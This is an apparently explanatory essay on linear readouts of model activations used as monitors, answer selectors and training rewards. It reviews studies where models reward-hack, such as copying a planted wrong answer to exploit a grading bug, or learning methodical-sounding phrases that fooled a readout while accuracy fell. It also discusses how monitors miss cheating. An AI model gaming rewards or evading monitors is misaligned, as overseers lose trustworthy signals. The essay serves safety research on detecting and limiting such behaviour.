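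The next step is to train a system on data about what people want. The data will contain mistakes, but the system could score well by using the concept of human values it already has. Wentworth hopes the mistakes will be too irregular for the system to do better by modelling how people produced the labels. In Friedl and colleagues' first theorem, by contrast, the mistakes follow a learnable pattern. The data would have to be good enough to single out human values but too noisy to reveal the labelling process, and Wentworth concedes that no such data may exist. If the concept is there, Wentworth gives this step a 10 to 20% chance of working, which makes the whole path about 10% likely to succeed. The main failure Wentworth expects is a system that learns to look as if it is doing what people want.

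One reader replied that a network good enough to represent human values would also represent what various groups of people say about values. Labels based on what people say would match one of these concepts better than they match the values themselves. This is the human simulator problem again, and careful labelling wouldn't rule it out.

Another reader pointed out that, in ordinary data, human values go together with smiles, approval and money in the bank. A readout of any of these could pass a normal test, but a system that tried hard to raise the score would find ways to increase the smiles without the rest. The same reader predicted that different networks would differ on whether to classify petrified trees or plastic Christmas trees as trees. These differences do little harm when a network only labels photographs, but they matter more when another system searches for whatever scores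 highest, since the search may lead to unusual cases.

A third reply is that accurate prediction doesn't settle what the concept should include. Someone may resolve to eat less and still binge regularly. A good predictor has to represent both the resolution and the craving, but the person may regard only the resolution as one of their values.

People can usually tell what someone means by "human values" from a few examples alone. This suggests that the concept is not arbitrary, but it mainly shows that people agree about ordinary cases.

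An experiment could settle part of the disagreement. Researchers could collect cases where people approved of something but changed their minds after learning more. They could then fit a readout to people's first judgements about other cases and check whether its scores for the collected cases match the first verdicts or the later ones. If they match the later verdicts, that would be good evidence that the readout doesn't just predict what the original judges would say, although the better-informed judges could still be wrong.

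## Using a readout as a training reward or a monitor

The harm from a readout's errors depends on how the overseer uses the score. If the overseer only monitors it, errors can cause missed warnings and unnecessary checks, but they don't change how the system behaves. If the system withholds answers that score badly, errors affect which answers people see. Choosing the best-scoring of several answers is riskier, because it favours answers whose scores are too high. Training the system on the score is riskiest, because it changes the system until high scores are common, even if they come from errors in the readout. Researchers call this push towards high scores optimisation pressure.

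### Watching for a rare event

The main drawback of using a readout as a monitor is false alarms. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, built a detector for reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing the intended task. A small network summarises a record of what an AI agent did, and a linear readout scores the summary. The detector caught 83% of reward hacking at a threshold that flagged 5% of honest work. Its AUC was 0.947, about the same as that of a language model reading the same records, and it cost roughly a ten-thousandth as much to run.

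The table shows what would happen if a detector this accurate watched 10,000 tasks.

| Tasks with reward hacking | Real cases caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 830 | 450 | 65% |
| 1 in 100 | 83 | 495 | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |

The detector is equally good in every row. For half of the alerts in the last row to be real, it would have to flag only 0.08% of honest tasks while still catching 83% of the hacking. Measuring a rate that low is also laborious, since it would take about 12,000 honest tasks to produce ten false alarms.

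False alarms are a further problem, because a value readout gives a new reading at every step and each one could trigger an alert. Suppose an alert for sudden drops has a 5% chance of going off wrongly at each of 40 moves in a chess game. If the errors are independent, the alert will go off at least once in about 87% of normal games.

An overseer can have a slower, more accurate reviewer check only the flagged cases. In the last row, the reviewer would read about 500 records instead of 10,000. If it recognised 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirmed 5% of the false alarms, about 7 real alerts and 25 false ones would remain. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues recommend linear readouts for this first stage when screening for attempts to get around a model's safety training, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. Their readouts did about as well as a separate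 classifier 2% of the model's size and needed almost no extra computation.

### What a readout adds to reading the output

An accurate detector may still give the overseer no new information. In a small experiment in 2026, a researcher trained a language model with half a billion parameters on arithmetic and planted a bug in the grading program so that it also accepted the answer you get by treating every minus sign as a plus. The model never found this bug on its own, so the researcher printed that wrong answer in the prompt as a previous attempt, showed the model an example of copying it, and made the sums long enough that honest attempts often failed. Within about five training steps, the model copied the wrong answer every time.

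A linear readout separated copied answers from honest ones with an AUC of 0.998, but checking whether the answer matched the number in the prompt identified every copied answer. The size of the answer alone gave an AUC of 0.98, because ignoring minus signs makes totals larger. Before the model had written anything, the readout's AUC was 0.565, so it gave almost no advance warning.

The researcher then tried to produce subtler cheating by requiring several lines of working. The model got better at arithmetic instead of learning to fake the working, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. The experiment used one small model and single training runs, so it doesn't show that subtle cheating is rare elsewhere.

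Readouts of other behaviours also depend on visible text. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested readouts for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Removing the words that revealed the behaviour lowered their AUC by 0.08 to 0.38.

A readout is more useful before the output exists. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) fits linear readouts to the activations of a robot's control network at each time step, to monitor the robot while it is still acting. A warning before the robot drops something is useful even if the accident would be obvious afterwards.

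A readout may also help when people can't easily check the output, as with security flaws in code. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* fits a readout to a language model's activations as it reviews code, aiming to recover warning signs that don't appear in the model's answer. The labels come from pairs of Python functions, one with a flaw and one with the flaw fixed. Because both functions in a pair do the same job, the readout can't succeed just by detecting risky topics.

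### Withholding uncertain answers

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026) compared several uses of a single readout. It was a Stanford course project that tested one task on two small models from the same family, so it deserves only modest weight. In the task, Countdown, the model must combine three or four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. A short program can check any answer, so Countdown doesn't need a readout, but the program makes it possible to measure how well the readout would have done if no such check existed.

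Researchers trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model using a program's verdict as the reward. They then fitted a linear readout at the token that ends the model's reasoning, just before it writes an answer. On 406 new problems, the readout predicted with an AUC of 0.98 whether the answer would be right.

The model solved 55% of the problems when it always answered. When it answered only if the readout scored above 0.86, it attempted about half of them and got 98% of those right. A model with 1.5 billion parameters got 93% right when it answered at a similar rate. The average score was within 0.4 percentage points of the smaller model's true accuracy, so an overseer could track performance without grading any answers.

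Withholding answers that score below a threshold already applies some selection pressure, because overestimated answers are more likely than others to pass. But the model doesn't generate extra answers to find one that scores high, so the number of overestimated answers that pass can't grow.

### Choosing the best of several answers

Best-of-N selection has a model write N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the answer's true value plus an error. If values and errors both follow normal curves, with typical sizes s and e, the highest of N scores exceeds the average by

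m × √(s² + e²)

where m is the average highest value in N draws from a standard normal curve, or 1.77 for N = 16. On average, a fraction e² / (s² + e²) of this excess is error.

Suppose answers to a question have an average chance of success of 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the readout's errors have a standard deviation of 0.04. Then 64% of any apparent gain is error. The last column of the table also assumes that one answer in a thousand has a flaw that makes the readout score it 0.99, although its true chance of success is only 0.10.

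| Answers to choose from | Score of the chosen answer | Its true chance of success | True chance with the rare flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.27 |

If the readout has only ordinary errors, choosing from more answers keeps helping, though the answers improve less than their scores do. If it also has the rare flaw, choosing from more answers eventually does harm. A test on 500 random answers could easily miss the flaw, because there is a 61% chance that none of them would be flawed.

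*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a robot-control model. At each step the model proposed up to 75 short sequences of actions, and a physics simulator scored them for safety and progress. The researchers deliberately introduced errors into the simulator, such as misplacing objects by about 10 centimetres, then rescored the chosen actions with the accurate version. In a task with a frying pan, going from 5 to 75 proposals raised the reward predicted by the flawed simulator from 0.119 to 0.196, while the accurate simulator's reward for the same actions fell from 0.004 to −0.001.

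They chose that task because it shows the effect clearly. Across all 60 tasks and three kinds of simulator error, choosing from 75 proposals instead of taking the first one raised the rate of safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%. The accurate simulator raised it to 49.8%, so on average the errors removed about half of the gain.

Rejecting every action that the simulator predicts to be unsafe doesn't solve the problem. With random errors in the objects' positions, the number of chosen actions that looked safe but weren't rose from 95 to 161 when the number of proposals increased from 5 to 75. Choosing at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely, worked somewhat better than always taking the top one, raising safe completion from about 48% to 52–53% for two of the three kinds of error.

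### Q-Probe and its successors

In *Q-Probe*, Li, Jelassi and colleagues (2024) applied this kind of random choice to a linear readout of a language model. They had a code-writing model produce 48 programs for each task and scored each program with a weighted sum of activations from one layer. They then chose program i with probability proportional to exp(Qᵢ/β), where Qᵢ is its score and a smaller β favours high scores more strongly. The readout had about 4,000 weights and took a few seconds to fit.

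| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One random program | 29% |
| The program from taking the most probable token each time | 38% |
| Readout fitted by squared error | 38% |
| Readout fitted to make good choices | 46% |
| At least one of the 48 programs works | 76% |

The squared-error readout did no better than generating a single program by taking the most probable token each time, and it got slightly worse as the number of programs grew. Li, Jelassi and colleagues suggest that the readout learned mostly which tasks were hard, which doesn't help choose between programs for the same task. For the better readout, they adjusted the weights to raise the probability of choosing a program that passes its tests.

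They also proved that, with unlimited samples, the method produces answer a to prompt x with probability proportional to

p₀(a|x) × exp(Q(x,a)/β)

where p₀ is the original model's probability. This is exactly the policy that maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the original model. The KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved. It is the average, over the new policy's answers, of log(new probability / original probability). Q-Probe can therefore imitate a model trained to maximise the readout's score with a penalty for change, without altering the model.

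A later method, from *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), reads more of the activations. It computes a reward and a weight for every token from all layers, then takes the weighted average as the score. On competition maths, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 47.2% of problems with one attempt. Using the score to choose among several attempts raised that to 55.4% with 4 attempts, 59.4% with 16 and 62.6% with 64.

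With a smaller Llama model, accuracy fell from 54.6% with 16 attempts to 53.6% with 64. With 500 test problems, that drop could be chance, but one of the full-sized reward models in the comparison got much worse on school-level maths, where its accuracy fell from 54.8% with 4 attempts to 43.4% with 64. Xu and colleagues used their readout of changes in value to choose between paragraphs in a similar way.

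Using the Countdown readout to choose the best of 16 attempts also raised the smaller model's accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0% and the larger model's by 8.6 points. Yeung and Ramaswamy could also save computing power by making one attempt at a time and stopping once the readout's score passed 0.95. This took 6.3 attempts on average instead of 16, a saving of 60%, with no loss of accuracy.

Steering the model along the readout's direction changed its accuracy no more than steering it in random directions, so a readout can be useful for selection but not for steering.

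### Training against the score

Best-of-N selection can make an answer at most N times as common, because an answer can be selected only if it is among the N samples. If a model writes an answer once in a million attempts, best-of-16 will select it at most 16 times in a million. Training has no such limit, because each update changes the model that writes the next batch. If each round makes a high-scoring answer four times as common, ten rounds make it about a million times as common.

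The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the original model. With a penalty of β, the optimal policy is the one Q-Probe approaches with unlimited samples. In the example with the rare flaw, 11% of this policy's answers would be flawed at a β of 0.1, and 92% at a β of 0.05. Q-Probe with 48 samples could choose flawed answers at most 5% of the time.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied this problem by training against one reward model and judging the results with another that stood in for the true reward. The second model's score rose at first, roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and then levelled off or fell. Reinforcement learning reached a larger KL divergence than best-of-N before it overoptimised. But N limits the KL divergence of best-of-N, while in reinforcement learning the divergence kept growing for as long as training continued.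 *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the maximum for best-of-N as log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000.

The amount of labelled data also limits how far training can usefully go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, modelled learning from M comparisons between answers and proved that the gain in true reward is at most

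σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the KL divergence, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Even with p = 1, the gain is at most 3.9σ with a thousand comparisons and 5.4σ with a million. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the original model doesn't raise the bound.

The proof assumes that comparing answers gives no information about any other answers. A readout of pretrained activations might do better by detecting what good answers have in common. But the same square-root-of-a-logarithm pattern closely fitted experiments with real reward models.

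### How the Countdown reward failed

Yeung and Ramaswamy also trained the 0.5-billion-parameter model with the readout's score as its only reward. They kept the checking program running only to record true performance. One run started from the model they had already trained on Countdown. For about 30 steps, the readout's score and the program's verdicts stayed close together. By step 99, the average score had risen from 0.45 to 0.99, while the average verdict had fallen from 0.57 to 0.32. In a second run, which started from a version with no previous reinforcement learning, the average score rose from 0.47 to 0.99 and the average verdict fell from 0.30 to 0.17.

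The model from the second run had learned to sound methodical. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted how many of seven kinds of phrase, such as "step by step" or "this works", appeared in each answer's reasoning. After ordinary training on the program's verdicts, 15% of answers contained at least three kinds, and answers with more kinds were more often right. After the second run, every answer contained at least three, and the number of kinds had almost no relation to whether the answer was right. For example, when asked to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, the model gave (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which is 84.

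This is the same problem as the rare flaw in the earlier table, except that these phrases weren't rare. The readout was trained on answers in which a methodical style and correctness were correlated. Its AUC of 0.98 was accurate for those answers, and the readout was still useful for choosing the best of 16. Using it as a training reward broke the correlation because the style was easier to produce than correct answers.

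After the first run, steering along the readout's direction raised accuracy by 8 points more than steering along a random direction did. Yeung and Ramaswamy take this as a sign that training had made the model start using the readout's direction. With about 100 test cases, a difference of that size could be due to chance, and it disappeared when they steered harder. They didn't repeat the reward experiment with the larger model.

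### A readout reward that worked

*Features as Rewards* reports the opposite result for a much larger model, Gemma-3-12B, and a different task, reducing hallucinations (false claims that a model presents as fact). The researchers trained four readouts on labels from another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which checked claims by searching the web. The first readout finds factual claims in Gemma's text, and the second estimates whether each one is false. When the second flags a claim, Gemma must keep, retract or correct it in a separate conversation. The other two readouts score the retractions and corrections, and these scores are part of the training reward.

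After 360 training steps, the whole system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. The researchers divide this into three parts:

- 10 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place.
- 35 points came from inserting retractions and corrections into the text as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the text more accurate.
- 13 points came from the retractions and corrections themselves.

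The 58% figure also includes the effect of using the same readouts to choose the best of 32 retractions or corrections. The original model, before training on the readouts' scores, had a reduction of about 31% with monitoring and inserted corrections, so the training accounts for only part of the improvement.

The improvement doesn't seem to come from saying less, since the trained model made 63.4 factual claims per answer without inserted corrections and the original made 63.6. Its scores on standard tests hardly changed, and Gemini preferred its answers to the original's 50.9% of the time. The readouts also remained useful for selecting among more candidate corrections, with the success rate still rising as the number of candidates increased to 256. Running the readouts cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check everything.

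The main weakness of this evidence is that Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the results. If the readouts had learned Gemini's mistakes, training could have exploited those mistakes without lowering the grade. The researchers checked many labels by hand, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

Several differences from the Countdown study could explain the contrast:

- *Features as Rewards* computed the training reward from the activations of a frozen copy of the original model. The model in training could raise its score only by changing its text. In the Countdown study, the activations came from the latest version of the model in training, so it could also raise its score by changing how it represented the same text.
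- The Gemma reward multiplied the readout's score by two others, for being readable and for staying on topic. An answer needed all three to do well. The Countdown reward was the readout's score alone.
- Gemma had to write a short response to a particular claim, which left less room for tricks than a whole chain of reasoning. Its readouts also drew on activations from the whole response, while the Countdown readout used a single token.
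- Gemma is 24 times as large as the Countdown model, and its activations may represent factual accuracy more clearly than the smaller model's represent correct arithmetic.

Freezing the network is probably not the whole explanation. The methodical phrases in the Countdown answers were visible in the text, so a frozen network might have scored them just as highly. Longer training doesn't explain the difference either, since Gemma trained for more steps. The researchers acknowledge that further optimisation could still lead Gemma to exploit the readouts. Repeating the Countdown experiment with a frozen network, and then with extra scores, would help separate these explanations.

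### Limiting what a high score can earn

Yeung and Ramaswamy tried two safer ways to use their readout in training. One multiplied the readout's score by the checking program's verdict, which was 1 for a right answer and at most 0.1 for a wrong one. This capped the reward for a wrong answer at 0.1, however methodical it sounded. In the other, the model wrote eight answers to each problem and trained on only the four with the highest readout scores, with the verdict as the reward. Training did not collapse in either version. The model's first answers were right 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points more often than after ordinary training, but these gains were too small to rule out chance.

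A trainer can also use a monitor to penalize a model, by subtracting points from its ordinary reward when the monitor flags its output. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested this on programming tasks whose tests had a loophole. A model earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that runs, and lost 3 points when the monitor flagged it. A monitor that is right 90% of the time flags 90% of cheating attempts and 10% of honest ones. With that monitor, cheating earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points on average. Honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time, so they earn an average of 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25 points, which is more than cheating earns despite the monitor's mistakes.

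This calculation works only if the monitor's mistakes are random. If a monitor consistently misses one kind of cheating, answers that cheat that way earn the full 3.5 points. In the experiments, simulated monitors with random errors and 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training. Training against a detector can also make the detector less informative. When Wong and colleagues dropped flagged answers from training instead of penalising them, the readouts kept their original relation to the activations, but some runs still learned to cheat.

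Each of these methods relies mainly on a second source of reward. Multiplying by the result of an automatic check requires a program that can test whether an answer is right, and an overseer who has one could use that result alone. Where no such check exists, the closest substitute in these studies is Gemma's two extra scores, which penalise unreadable or off-topic text but not a fluent, relevant correction that is false.
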